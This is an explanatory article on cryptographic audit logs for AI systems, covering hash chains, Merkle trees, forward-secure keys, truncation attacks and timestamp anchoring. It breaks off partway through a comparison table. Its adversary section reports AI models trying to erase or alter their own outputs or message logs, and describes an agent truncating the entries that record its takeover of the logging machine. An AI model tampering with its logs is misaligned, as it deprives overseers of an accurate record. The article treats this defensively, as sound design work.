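# Trust boundaries in AI audit logging: what external anchoring and hardware key management can and cannot guarantee

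## The parts of an AI audit log and what it is asked to prove

An audit log is a record of a system's events, kept so that others can later check what happened. For a system built on a large language model, the most important events are users' requests and the model's outputs. When the model works as an agent, calling tools and running commands, the log also covers those actions, the policy checks that came before them and any human approval. The organisation that runs the model, called the operator, usually runs the log too and reads it to find faults. Auditors, regulators and courts read it when the operator and somebody else disagree about what the system did.

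A log used in a dispute must meet a higher standard than one used to find faults, because one of the parties wrote it. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a design for verifiable chat transcripts, lists the weaknesses of today's conversation records. Anyone can forge a screenshot or edit exported text, a sharing link often leads to a page that the provider can still change, and the provider alone decides how it stores and displays past conversations. Courts already rely on such records. In the American cases *VCT* cites, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, confidence in the transcripts rested on seized devices, on admissions, or on the assumption that nobody had tampered with the platform's logs.

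Cryptography offers several tools against this weakness, most of them decades old. How much they help depends on who might be cheating and what the log has to show.

### One answer, from request to verifier

A company might serve paying customers a model that produces one output a second, and seal its log in batches of 100 outputs. Every 100 seconds, the company computes one short fingerprint of the whole batch and signs it in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that holds a private key and signs on request without releasing the key. It then deposits the signed fingerprint with an outside party, which adds a timestamp. This deposit is the external anchor.

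Some weeks later, a customer disputes the answer she received at 14:03. She remembers that the answer was yes, but the company produces a log entry showing that it was no. Either side may be wrong or lying, so a good log would protect the company from a false claim as much as the customer from a false record.

If the first batch starts at midnight, the answer given at 14:03:00 is entry 81 of the batch that ran from 14:01:40 to 14:03:20. Each entry records the time in hours and minutes, and its position in the batch shows its order among entries from the same minute.

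The customer's request goes to the company's server, which passes it to the model, and the output returns by the same path. The capture point is the place on that path where the recorder intercepts the traffic. A recorder beside the model captures the raw output, while one at the edge of the company's network captures what the customer received, including any changes made by filters.

The recorder turns the request and the output into a log entry, which must have one fixed form because a fingerprint depends on every byte. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) warns that two systems may otherwise fingerprint different byte strings that they treat as the same event. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype log for tool-using agents that avoids this problem with a binary format that fixes the order of fields and the encoding of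 numbers. For each event, the prototype puts a small record in the log and the full text in separate encrypted storage, tied to the record by its fingerprint. An auditor can then check that a record belongs to the log without reading the conversation behind it.

| Part | What it does with the 14:03 answer | Who normally controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture point | Sees the request and the output | Operator |
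| Recorder | Writes them down as entry 81 | Operator |
| Store | Holds the entry and its encrypted text | Operator, or a cloud provider that it pays |
| Signing key | Signs the fingerprint of the batch | Operator decides what to sign; the HSM guards the key |
| External anchor | Holds the fingerprint with a time attached | A timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain |
| Verifier | Checks entry 81 against the anchor | An auditor, a regulator, a court's expert or the customer |

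The operator controls everything in the table up to the signature. CloudTrail, the service that logs activity in a customer's Amazon cloud account, instead separates the store from the key. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* explains that Amazon fingerprints each log file, signs an hourly summary with a key it holds, and delivers the log files and the summary to the customer's storage. A customer who edits the files there cannot produce a matching signature, though Amazon could. Xing and colleagues go further by requiring both the user and the server to sign the state of the user's account, so that neither can issue a new version alone.

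### Hash functions and signatures

The fingerprint, or digest, is the fixed-length output of a hash function, which accepts input of any length. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits (32 bytes) whether the input is one word or a year of conversations. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* from NIST, the US government's standards institute, requires such a function to be one-way, meaning that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a digest chosen in advance. The function must also be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest. A digest therefore identifies one exact input in practice, although in principle infinitely many inputs share it.

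Dang's *Secure Hash Standard* describes digests as a way to detect whether a message has changed since its digest was generated. To check, a verifier hashes the message again and compares the result with the earlier digest. But anyone can compute a digest, including the person who altered the message. If the company keeps entry 81 and its digest in the same database, an administrator who edits the entry can replace the digest too, and the two will match. The comparison can reveal such an edit only if the verifier gets the old digest from somewhere the editor could not reach, which is the purpose of external anchors.

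A digital signature adds evidence of who signed a message. The signer keeps a private key secret and can share the matching public key with anyone. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from the message, and anyone with the public key can check that signature but can't create a new one. NIST's *Digital Signatures* states that this gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards.

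Both assurances rest on control of the private key. NIST defines non-repudiation as a service that lets a third party verify that data came from an entity "in possession of the private key". A valid signature on the 14:03 batch shows that the company's key signed it, but not which employee or program requested the signature or whether the entries are true. According to the standard, its algorithms are not expected to withstand a large quantum computer, which is a further problem for logs that must last for decades. NIST published newer standards for signatures that should resist one in August 2024.

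### Hash chains

Signing each entry separately would protect its text but not the sequence of entries. An administrator could delete entry 81, and the other 99 signatures would remain valid. A hash chain links the entries by including in each one the digest of the entry before it, so entry 82 contains the digest of entry 81.

Suppose the company's log used such a chain and the administrator changed entry 81 after the batch was full. The digest inside entry 82 would no longer match entry 81. He could correct entry 82, but that would change entry 82's own digest and break the link to entry 83, so he would have to continue through entry 100. The complete logging system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built adds about 48 microseconds per event at the median, so rewriting the 20 entries would take only around a millisecond.

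A chain therefore gives no protection against someone who can rewrite all of it. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a safety design for robots controlled by a language model, notes that chaining alone does not stop an attacker from deleting its whole log or replacing it with a new chain. It proposes periodically signing the latest digest or depositing it with a separate trusted service. Anyone who holds a later digest can detect a change to anything before it.

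### A Merkle tree with four entries

To connect entry 81 in a chain with the last digest in the batch, a verifier must work through every entry in between. A Merkle tree gives the same protection with a much shorter proof. It hashes each entry, then hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one digest remains, the Merkle root.

Three rounds of hashing are enough for four entries, e1 to e4. H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining strings end to end.

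```
a = H(0 ‖ e1)    b = H(0 ‖ e2)    c = H(0 ‖ e3)    d = H(0 ‖ e4)

g = H(1 ‖ a ‖ b)                  h = H(1 ‖ c ‖ d)

k = H(1 ‖ g ‖ h)
```

The root is k. The leading 0 or 1 follows IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, an internet standard for public logs of website certificates. This prefix makes entries hash differently from pairs, so nobody can pass off an inner digest of the tree as an entry.

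Suppose e3 is the disputed answer and the verifier already has k from a source she trusts. The company gives her e3 and two digests, d and g. She hashes e3 to get c, combines c with d to get h, and combines g with h. If the result equals k, e3 was in the batch, in third place, with exactly this text. The two digests are all she learns about the other three conversations.

If the company gives her an altered e3, her first step produces a different c, which leads to a different h and a root that is not k. The company may also invent new values for d and g, but the hash function makes it infeasible to find values that still lead to k. Swapping e3 and e4 fails too, because H(1 ‖ c ‖ d) and H(1 ‖ d ‖ c) are different digests.

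A proof grows by one digest each time the number of entries in the batch doubles. The proof for entry 81 of 100 needs seven digests, or 224 bytes with SHA-256.

A verifier can also check that a log has grown without changes to its earlier entries. The standard calls the evidence for this a consistency proof. In its example, a log of four entries with root k gains three more, and the new root is the hash of k and l, a single digest that covers the additions. A verifier who kept k from last week needs only l to confirm that the first four entries are still in place and unaltered. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, describes a close predecessor of the standard's tree. It requires both kinds of proof from any logger that its users do not trust: that a given event is still present, and that the current log agrees with its earlier state.

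The company in the example builds a new tree for each batch, so it needs a link between batches. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who also tested batches of 100 events, hash each Merkle root M together with the sealed root R of the batch before:

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

If someone later removes a whole batch, the next sealed root no longer matches anything left in the log. The company does the same. The HSM signs R_t, and the outside party receives it.

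To check the disputed answer, the verifier decrypts the text of entry 81 and compares its digest with the record. She uses the seven digests to compute M, then combines M with the previous sealed root to get R. Finally, she checks the company's signature on R and compares R with the copy at the anchor. A mismatch at any step shows that something in the evidence has changed, but not always who changed it.

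### Tamper-evident is not tamper-proof

None of this stops the administrator from editing entry 81. The log is tamper-evident, which means a check can detect changes, whereas a tamper-proof log would prevent them. Vendors sell storage meant to prevent changes by accepting each piece of data once and refusing to overwrite it. In the slides for their paper, Crosby and Wallach object that the security of such "write only" appliances depends on their correct operation. A tamper-evident logger has to prove that it operated correctly, rather than leave the buyer to trust that it did.

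The proof is useful only if someone checks it. AWS tells customers that turning on integrity validation makes CloudTrail deliver the signed summaries but does not validate any files, so someone still has to run the check. If an intruder wipes the store, the anchored root still shows that a batch existed, but nobody can recover its text from the hash.

### Where the trust boundary runs

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes a trust boundary as a logical construct that separates areas with different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network, or two virtual machines. For audit logs, it is more useful to define the trust boundary more narrowly, as the line between the components that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold and those that may misbehave without breaking it.

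Shostack + Friends Blog's *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)* reports that some learners got stuck on the meaning of "trust" and stayed stuck. Here, a trusted component is one that could break the guarantee if it misbehaved, whether or not it deserves anyone's confidence, so it is better to have fewer of them.

Each guarantee has its own trust boundary. To accept that entry 81 has not changed since the company anchored its batch, a verifier must rely on the hash function, the anchor and her own computer. She can accept this even if the store, its administrators and the company's management are all dishonest, so the company is outside the boundary. To accept that entry 81 gives the answer the customer received, she must rely on the capture point and the recorder. The company runs both, so it is inside the boundary for this claim.

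People often call a log "verifiable" when they have proved a claim of the first kind but are advertising one of the second. Brömme is more careful, noting that an append-only log inside the operator's own domain may give evidence of tampering, but that one still has to trust the operator.

### Eight properties

People who call a log trustworthy may mean that it has any of eight properties. These properties are easy to confuse because an honestly run system has all of them, but an attack can remove one and leave the rest.

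| Property | What it means | An attack on the example that breaks it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has altered or removed an entry since the recorder wrote it | At 14:03:10, before the batch closes, an administrator changes "yes" to "no" in entry 81 |
| Order | The entries stand in the sequence in which the outputs left the model | Before the batch closes, he swaps entries 81 and 82, which both read 14:03 |
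| Authorship | The party that the signature names produced the sealed batch | A contractor with a stolen HSM login seals the correct batch from his own machine |
| Time | The time in the entry is the time of the answer | Someone has set the recorder's clock ten minutes slow, so the entry reads 13:53 |
| Single history | Every verifier sees the same log | The company shows the regulator the true log and the customer a doctored one with its own valid seals |
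| Completeness | Every output that the system produced has an entry | The company answers this customer from a spare server that has no recorder |
| Truth of content | The entry, when the recorder wrote it, matched the request and the output | The recorder writes "no" where the model answered "yes", and the company never touches the entry again |
| Availability | A verifier can obtain the entries and the proofs | The company refuses to release the key that decrypts entry 81 |

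The administrator in the first row succeeds because he acts before the batch closes. No sealed root exists until 14:03:20, so the company signs and anchors the altered text as if it were the original. If he had waited until 14:04, when the anchor was in place, the verifier would have detected the change.

Readers most often confuse integrity with truth of content. A log has integrity if it preserves whatever the recorder wrote, so a Merkle tree preserves a false entry just as it preserves a true one. A log's content can be true even when the model's answer is wrong. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a true log records "Sydney" as the model's answer.

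The case of the two histories isolates a single failure less well than the others do, because a doctored log is false or incomplete as well as different. But the regulator holds the true version and finds that it has the other seven properties. She cannot tell from it that the customer's expert has a different one.

Authorship is a weaker property than it sounds. In the contractor's case, the entries are correct and the signature is mathematically valid, but the use of the company's key doesn't prove that the entries came from the company's recorder.

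Published designs usually promise a subset of the eight. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their full system against four attacks: editing an entry, deleting one, reordering entries, and presenting different histories to different verifiers. It detected every attempt and raised no false alarms. These attacks test integrity, order and a single history. The result is expected, since a changed entry yields a changed digest whenever the code is correct, so the test measures the quality of the implementation more than the strength of the idea. Completeness is an explicit non-goal of the paper, and the recorder protects only the events that reach it. The parties must also arrange availability separately, because the anchor holds a 32-byte root and none of the evidence behind it.

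### Four adversaries

Whether a property holds depends on who is trying to break it, and papers differ widely in which attackers they consider. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026), which describes a design for signing and logging a language model's use of tools, gives a formula for the upper limit on an attacker's chance of success, in which the term for tampering is vanishingly small. But the paper excludes insider attacks, a fully compromised model runtime, dishonest auditors and key extraction from an HSM. The formula may well be correct, but it doesn't cover the attackers a customer in a dispute would worry about most.

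An **outside intruder** starts with no rights in the system, then gains control of the machine that writes the log at the compromise time, t_c. The machine recorded events accurately before t_c, so there is a true history to protect, and the intruder usually wants to remove the traces of the break-in. Entries written after t_c can't be trusted in the same way. Crosby and Wallach add that outsiders do not know when a logger is compromised, so a verifier may be unable to tell whether an entry was written before or after t_c.

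The **insider** already has legitimate access, but usually not to everything. A database administrator can edit entry 81 but may have no way to make the HSM sign. An engineer who maintains the recorder can change what it writes next week but has no control over last week's anchored batches. Dividing these powers among several people helps against a single insider, but not if those people cooperate.

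If the **operator** itself is the adversary, it does not have to break into anything. The company in the example owns the capture point, the recorder and the store, and it decides what the HSM signs, so in effect its t_c is the day the log began. Only the anchor and the verifier are outside its control, and even the verifier depends on the company for the text of the entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues design for disputes in which the operator has an incentive to alter past records, and Xing and colleagues also allow for a malicious server.

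The last adversary, an **AI agent** that can write to its own log, is newer. An agent with command-line access to the machine that stores its log may have the same powers as an intruder or an insider, even if its operator is honest. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs, though none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see.

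Here the operator and the verifier both want a record that the agent cannot tamper with. The operator can move the recorder and the store to where the agent cannot access them, and keep the capture point on a path that the agent's actions must go through. That puts the agent outside the trust boundary. The customer who disputes an answer gains less from this, because the company still owns the recorder.

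## Why a log cannot vouch for entries written after a compromise

An intruder who takes control of the machine that writes a log can rewrite old entries and add new ones. Cryptography can expose the rewriting, but it gives a verifier no way to recognise a false new entry. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) considers a logging machine that may be broken into and that has only occasional contact with a second, secure machine. After a break-in, they write, the logging machine "will write to the log whatever the attacker wants it to write". Their scheme therefore protects only entries made before the break-in, and the journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), limits its claim in the same way.

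### Why no check on the entry can help

The limit follows from a short argument:

1. The logging machine makes each entry from the data it receives and the secrets it holds.
2. From the compromise time, t_c, the adversary controls that machine and every secret on it.
3. The adversary can therefore produce any entry that the honest machine could have produced, with the same tag or signature.
4. A check on the entry alone gives the same result for identical entries, so it cannot tell a false one from an honest one.

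Suppose an intruder has controlled the company's recorder since noon. At 14:03 the model answers "yes", and the intruder makes the recorder write "no". An uncompromised recorder would have written the same bytes if the model had answered "no", so no calculation on those bytes can show which answer the model gave. A longer key or a stronger hash function would not help, because the intruder does not need to break either.

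The premises do not hold for every system, because some designs let another party contribute to the entry. If the customer signs her request on her own computer, the intruder cannot invent a request in her name. But the answer comes from the company, so he can still log a false answer to a genuine request unless the design also requires her to confirm the answer she receives.

Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, say that a log cannot vouch for entries written after a compromise unless a remote server or a trusted piece of hardware periodically renews the machine's keys. Renewal helps only if the intruder has copied a key and left, because his copy stops working at the next renewal. An intruder who still controls the machine can use the new key, just as he could keep requesting signatures from an HSM without having its key.

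The argument also covers only checks on the entry itself. A verifier may have other evidence, such as the customer's own copy of the answer. If that copy contradicts entry 81, the verifier knows that one of them is wrong, but the log's cryptography can't help her decide which.

### Erasing keys to protect the past

Entries from before t_c are easier to protect because the intruder was not yet on the machine when it wrote them. A log has forward integrity if someone who takes over the machine and learns every secret on it at that moment still cannot alter earlier entries without detection. Ma and Tsudik credit Bellare and Yee with the first definition of this property for audit logs. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001; first version 1998) builds it from message authentication codes (MACs), which are short tags computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone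 with the key can both check tags and make new ones, which is the main difference from a digital signature.

If the key never changed, an intruder who found it could make a fresh tag for any entry in the log. The remedy is to use each key once and then destroy it:

```
tag_i   = MAC(K_i, entry_i)
K_(i+1) = H(K_i)
```

After the machine tags entry i, it computes the next key and overwrites the old one. Anyone who has K_i can use H to compute all later keys, but H is one-way, so they can't compute any earlier ones.

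Suppose the company starts such a log at midnight, and an intruder takes over the machine shortly after 01:23, just after it has tagged entry 5,000 and replaced the key. He finds 5,000 entries, their tags and a single key, K_5001. The table shows the results of four things he might try, assuming the verifier knows K_1 and checks every tag.

| What the intruder does | Keys he would need | Result of the check |
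|---|---|---|
| Changes the text of entry 3,000 | K_3000, which the machine has erased | The tag on entry 3,000 fails |
| Deletes entry 3,000 and moves the later ones up | K_3000 to K_4999, all erased | Every tag from position 3,000 to the last of the old entries fails |
| Writes a false entry 5,001 | K_5001, which he holds | The tag is valid |
| Deletes entries 4,991 to 5,000 and writes nothing more | None | All 4,990 remaining tags are valid |

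Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge in a footnote that an intruder who arrives before the machine has replaced the key can still alter the latest entry, in this case entry 5,000. The scheme also assumes that the machine destroys old keys. If a backup of its memory from midnight survives, the intruder can take K_1 from it and compute every later key.

Forward integrity can protect entries that have not yet been anchored. If the recorder had used a new key for every entry, the administrator who changed entry 81 before its batch closed would have been caught, because the recorder would already have erased the key he needed. To change the entry without being detected, he would have had to control the recorder by 14:03:00.

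### Who keeps the starting key

A verifier needs K_1 to recompute the other keys, so K_1 must be kept somewhere other than the logging machine. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the logging machine sends its starting key to the safe machine when it opens the log. This gives the safe machine evidence that the log exists, so an intruder cannot delete the whole file and claim that nobody ever started one. If the safe machine fails to confirm in time, the logging machine records the failure in the log and closes it, which stops an intruder from blaming a missing file on a lost message. When a log ends normally, the logging machine writes a closing entry and erases its last key. After that, even someone with full control of the machine cannot add an entry that passes verification.

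Anyone who holds K_1 can forge the entire log, because the same MAC key both creates and checks tags. An auditor given K_1 to check the company's log could therefore also rewrite it. Ma and Tsudik reduce this risk by having the machine keep two sets of tags under unrelated keys. The auditor gets the starting key for one set, and a trusted outside party holds the starting key for the other. The auditor can then check the log alone, but the outside party will detect any forgery she makes when it checks the log. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) instead uses public-key signatures, which let an auditor verify entries without being able to create them.

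### Truncation

The last row of the table describes a truncation attack, in which the intruder deletes entries from the end of the log, often the ones he most wants to remove. Suppose he broke in by sending the model ten requests that made it run his commands, and entries 4,991 to 5,000 record those requests. He can't alter these entries, but if he deletes them, the log contains no trace of how he got in.

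A hash chain doesn't solve this, because each link points backwards and any shortened chain is still valid. The intruder cannot continue the log from entry 4,990, however, because the next position requires K_4991, which the machine has erased. The log has to stop there, as if the machine had crashed or had nothing more to record. Ma and Tsudik observe that the outside party can't rule out truncation unless it knows how many entries to expect. It would know if the machine logged events at a fixed rate, but most systems log events as they happen. A sudden stop would look suspicious in a busy AI service, but might not in an internal tool that people use twice a day.

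Ma and Tsudik's answer is to replace the separate tags with one aggregate tag, μ, that covers the whole log:

```
μ_i = H(μ_(i−1) ‖ MAC(K_i, entry_i))
```

The machine overwrites the previous aggregate each time and erases the individual MAC along with the key. An intruder who breaks in after entry 5,000 therefore finds only one aggregate, μ_5000. To pass off a log that ends at entry 4,990 as complete, he needs μ_4990. He can't work backwards to it through H or compute it from the entries without the old keys. He can keep all 5,000 entries and add to them, or he can abandon the log, in which case the outside party, which knows the log exists, will ask where it is.

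Aggregation also saves the 64 bytes that a separate 256-bit hash and 256-bit MAC would add to every entry. However, a failed check shows that something has changed without showing where, and a verifier interested in one entry must process all of them. Keeping the individual tags as well would let a verifier check single entries, but the method of combining tags is public, so an intruder who finds the first 4,990 can compute a valid μ_4990 and present a log that stops there. Ma and Tsudik extended their schemes to prevent this. An intruder can also truncate the log this way by restoring an old copy of μ_4990 from a backup.

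A related attack exploits a shortcut in verification. Schneier and Kelsey compute each tag over a link in a hash chain, and argue that a correct tag on any link is essentially a tag on everything before it. A verifier can therefore check the chain herself and ask the safe machine to confirm only the last tag. But after t_c, the intruder makes the last tag. He can alter entries 4,991 to 5,000, recompute the chain, and put a valid tag on entry 5,001. The old tags no longer match the altered entries, but nobody checks them. Ma and Tsudik call this a delayed detection attack, because it succeeds only until the safe machine receives the full log and checks every tag.

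### Flaws in proofs and programs

The guarantee for old entries has often failed in practice. Ma and Tsudik also tested aggregate signatures that anyone can check. On a laptop, the fastest of three schemes took 5.55 milliseconds per entry, and the others took 11.66 and 30. In *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes*, Hartung (2017) later broke the two faster schemes, along with LogFAS, which its designers had presented as more efficient for verifiers. All three broken schemes had security proofs, and Hartung found the errors in them. His attacks do not concern the simpler aggregate MAC described above.

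Errors also occur in software that uses sound cryptography. Almost all modern Linux distributions install a logging service called journald, which has offered a form of forward integrity since 2012. Dörre and Ottenhues found in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald* that an intruder could forge any past entry without the checking tool noticing. Journald changes its key at fixed intervals, and the tool checked for old keys used on newer entries but not for newer keys used on old entries. An intruder could therefore rewrite last month's log and seal it with today's key. The intruder could also delete the end of a log, because intervals without entries left no seal and the tool could not distinguish them from deleted ones.

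The programmers fixed the forgery flaw in version 255 of systemd, the software suite that includes journald. They adopted a weaker form of the proposed fix for truncation, which still lets an intruder cut off some entries if someone had stopped journald shortly before the break-in. Even a perfect fix would leave entries in the current interval unprotected. With the 15-minute interval in Dörre and Ottenhues's example, a company that logs one output a second could have up to 900 unsealed outputs when an intruder breaks in.

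### Separate loggers, immediate copies and late discovery

Keeping the recorder and its keys on a separate machine prevents someone who breaks into the model's server from rewriting old entries or making tags. But the recorder still gets the model's answers from that server. If the server falsely reports "no", a recorder working correctly writes "no" and gives it a valid tag. Even if the recorder is never compromised, its entries are only as reliable as the data it receives. The trust boundary has moved to the capture point, and moving that point elsewhere raises other problems.

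Sending every entry away immediately is a stronger answer. Schneier and Kelsey concede that the problem their scheme addresses would not arise with a fast, reliable and permanent connection to the safe machine, because the intruder could not reach the entries already sent. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked an intruder through computer networks in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. The verifier must then rely on the receiving machine and the connection to it. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, who introduced LogFAS in *Efficient, Compromise Resilient and Append-Only Cryptographic Schemes for Secure Audit Logging* (2012), object that timely delivery is hard to guarantee while an active adversary is interfering with it. When the connection fails, the logging machine has to store entries locally, where an intruder can reach them.

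Schneier and Kelsey have the designer choose how often a machine contacts the safe machine, based on the expected rate of break-ins. If a machine were likely to be compromised once a minute, it should send its entries at least once or twice a minute. An external anchor applies the same idea but sends less data, because it sends a digest in place of the entries. Key evolution then protects what the machine has written since its last contact. None of these measures makes entries written after the compromise more reliable, because sending a false entry to the safe machine quickly does not make it true.

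Companies eventually discover many break-ins. A verifier could then reject everything after t_c and keep the rest, but she needs to know when t_c was, and a careful intruder can mislead her about it. Schneier and Kelsey call this the primary limitation of their work. The intruder may leave the old entries alone, keep the log going, and even add entries for a fake attack hours after the real one. If he took over at 09:00 and staged an attack for 14:00, a verifier who believed the log would accept five hours of entries under his control, covering 18,000 outputs at one per second.

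### What a valid tag shows about a model's output

A valid tag on entry 81 therefore shows that the entry's text is unchanged, provided that the intruder took over after the recorder wrote the entry. The tag is no evidence of when he took over, because an intruder who already had the key would have produced an equally valid one. The verifier has to date the break-in from a source the intruder did not control, such as another machine's network records, and should distrust every entry after the earliest plausible date.

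This uncertainty is a bigger problem in a log of model outputs than in many other logs. A false payment in a bank's ledger may conflict with another bank's records, but a false record of a language model's answer often conflicts with nothing except the customer's copy. Models can also give different answers to the same request, so a false answer may be as plausible as the real one, even if it says the opposite.

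If an AI agent takes control of the machine that logs its actions, forward integrity can preserve the commands it used to do so, if the recorder logged them before the agent succeeded. Those entries may be the most useful ones to investigators, but a truncation attack would remove them.

### An operator that is dishonest from the start

If the company itself is the adversary, t_c comes before the first entry, so there are no earlier entries for forward integrity to protect. The company's machine must know K_1 to start the log, and the company can keep a copy instead of erasing it. It can then recompute every key and retag any entry it still holds, even years later. Giving K_1 to an outside party doesn't help, because the company still has it, and neither do aggregate tags, because the company can compute a new aggregate from the beginning. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes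 a mailing-list message in which Kelsey acknowledged that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

Schneier and Kelsey nevertheless list among their applications a computer whose controller intends to "rewrite history". Another of their examples, an electronic wallet that a bank issues to a customer, may explain why. The customer carries the wallet, but its tamper-resistant casing is meant to keep the keys from her, so it can keep an accurate log until she breaks it open. When a company runs its recorder on its own ordinary server, no such casing keeps the keys from the company.

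Crosby and Wallach do not assume that the logger was ever honest. They point out that, under forward integrity, checking an entry the logger has just added is pointless, because the logger is honest before the compromise at t_c and there is no guarantee about new entries after it. If the logger may have been dishonest all along, that check becomes essential. In their design, the party that submits an event receives a signed commitment to the whole log and must immediately pass it on to auditors, at least one of whom must be honest.

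In the company's case, the customer's software could request proof of entry 81 as soon as the batch closed at 14:03:20. If the entry read "no", the customer would find out within seconds of receiving the answer "yes", instead of weeks later. If it read "yes", the company could not change it afterwards without contradicting a commitment that others already held. The guarantee would depend on her software at that moment and on one honest auditor, and no longer on the company erasing its keys. It would cover only the entries someone outside the company had checked. As Crosby and Wallach concede in their slides, the design cannot keep junk out of the log, so the company could still add conversations that never took place.

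## External timestamp anchoring: what a published digest proves

When the company deposits the sealed root of the 14:03 batch with an outside party, it gains evidence it could not have produced alone that the exact bytes behind that root existed no later than the time the outside party attached to it. This holds because the hash function is one-way. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) write in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* that "a hash value must follow its associated document in time". If the outside party had the root at 14:03:21, the text of all 100 entries had already been fixed by then.

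A published digest can show only that particular bytes existed no later than a certain time. It does not show who wrote the entries, whether they are true, or how long they had already existed. A company may also submit a root some time before the anchoring system accepts it. Brömme counts only the time from which others can verify that the system has included the digest and, where finality applies, the inclusion is final.

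### A timestamp service that might cheat

The outside party may also be dishonest. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) first describes a service that keeps a dated copy of every document its clients send. In the improved version, clients send only digests, which keeps the documents private, and the service signs each digest together with the date, so it doesn't need to store anything. But a service that colludes with a client can still sign a false date. If the company bribed it to put last month's date on a new root, the signature would still verify.

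Their main remedy is to link the timestamps of different clients. The service numbers its requests and includes in each certificate some data from the one before:

```
C_n = (n, t_n, id_n, y_n, L_n)
L_n = (t_(n−1), id_(n−1), y_(n−1), H(L_(n−1)))
```

Here y_n is the digest that client id_n submitted at time t_n, and L_n is the link. The service signs C_n and, once the next request arrives, tells client id_n who made that request.

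Suppose the company's root is request 501, after a law firm's request and before a hospital's. The company's certificate then contains the law firm's digest, and the hospital's certificate contains the company's root. To backdate a different root to this position, the company and the service would have to change a certificate that the hospital already holds. They cannot postdate a root either, because its certificate would need digests that the service has not yet received. A verifier who suspects collusion can ask the hospital for its certificate, then ask the next client, and so on.

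A timestamping service could still invent a chain of clients long enough to exhaust the most suspicious verifier. To make this much harder, Bayer and colleagues propose combining many requests in a Merkle tree and printing the root in a newspaper, which libraries will keep on microfilm. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *the first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and photographs from 2018 show Haber with the current hash in the *New York Times*. To change a published hash, a forger would have to replace copies of the newspaper in libraries and private hands.

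Haber and Stornetta also describe a scheme with no central service. The digest seeds a pseudorandom generator that selects k other clients, each of whom must sign the digest and the time. If a fraction ε of all clients would help a forger, the forger needs on average ε^(−k) attempts to find a digest that selects only accomplices. With a tenth of the clients dishonest and 20 signatures required, that is 10^20 attempts. The practical drawback is that the scheme needs clients who will respond immediately whenever asked.

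### Timestamp authorities

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), usually cited as RFC 3161, sets out a standard that relies on a trusted service, the timestamp authority. The company sends its root and a single-use random number. The authority returns a signed token containing the root, the time, a serial number and the same random number, so the company can tell that the reply is fresh. The token may also include an accuracy. A time of 14:03:21 with an accuracy of one second means that the authority created the token between 14:03:20 and 14:03:22.

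The standard forbids the authority from examining the digest beyond checking its length, and from identifying the requester in the token. A token is therefore no evidence of who requested it or what the digest represents. The authority would stamp two versions of the batch, one with "yes" in entry 81 and one with "no". Both tokens would be correct because both sets of bytes existed, so ruling out conflicting versions requires other tools.

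The standard doesn't require an authority to link its tokens, so their value depends on the authority's clock and private key. Adams and colleagues warn that if the key leaks, nobody can trust any token signed with it, even genuine tokens from years earlier, because a thief could backdate identical-looking forgeries. They suggest that the authority keep an audit trail of all its tokens, or that clients obtain tokens from two authorities. The second option would require the company to send one more request per batch, and a forger would need both keys.

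A token can also help keep the company's own signature credible after a key theft. If somebody steals access to the signing key in December, signatures dated October become doubtful, because the thief could have backdated them. A token from October that covers a signature shows that the signature existed before the theft.

### Renewing old timestamps

Timestamps depend more heavily on their hash function than many other records do. Haber and Stornetta note that if someone breaks that function, every earlier timestamp becomes questionable, whereas payments already made remain valid even if the function behind the payment system is broken. The remedy is to timestamp the old evidence again with a stronger method before the old one fails.

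The first proposal for renewing a timestamp was to stamp only the old certificate. Bayer and colleagues corrected this, because someone who can find two documents with the same old digest could attach the wrong one to the certificate. The new stamp has to cover the document and the certificate together. The company must therefore still have the log entries and hash them with the new function, rather than only stamping last year's roots again.

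### Transparency logs and public blockchains

A transparency log is a public, append-only Merkle tree, such as the website certificate logs that the IETF wrote its standard for. If the company submits its own root as an entry, it receives a proof that the root is in the tree, and consistency proofs let others check that no earlier entry has been changed or removed. But the log's operator sets the time on each new entry. *Beyond Identity Creation* (2026), which uses such a log to date proofs submitted by online identities, must therefore list as an assumption that the operator does not backdate entries.

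A public blockchain spreads this role over many computers that maintain one ledger. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a program of about 30 lines on the chain stores each sealed root with a pointer to the previous root, the submitting account, the batch number and the block time. The company can add a root without anyone's permission, and anyone can read it.

Blockchain timestamps can be imprecise. *OConsent* (2022), a design for recording people's consent to the use of their data, puts the uncertainty of a Bitcoin block's timestamp at two hours. The order of roots on the chain is also weak evidence of the order of events, because it can depend on fees and network delays, as Brömme points out.

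Bindschaedler and colleagues compare the main kinds of anchor as follows.

| Anchor | What it rests on | What the parties must agree on first | Who can verify it | Does it survive the operator's failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
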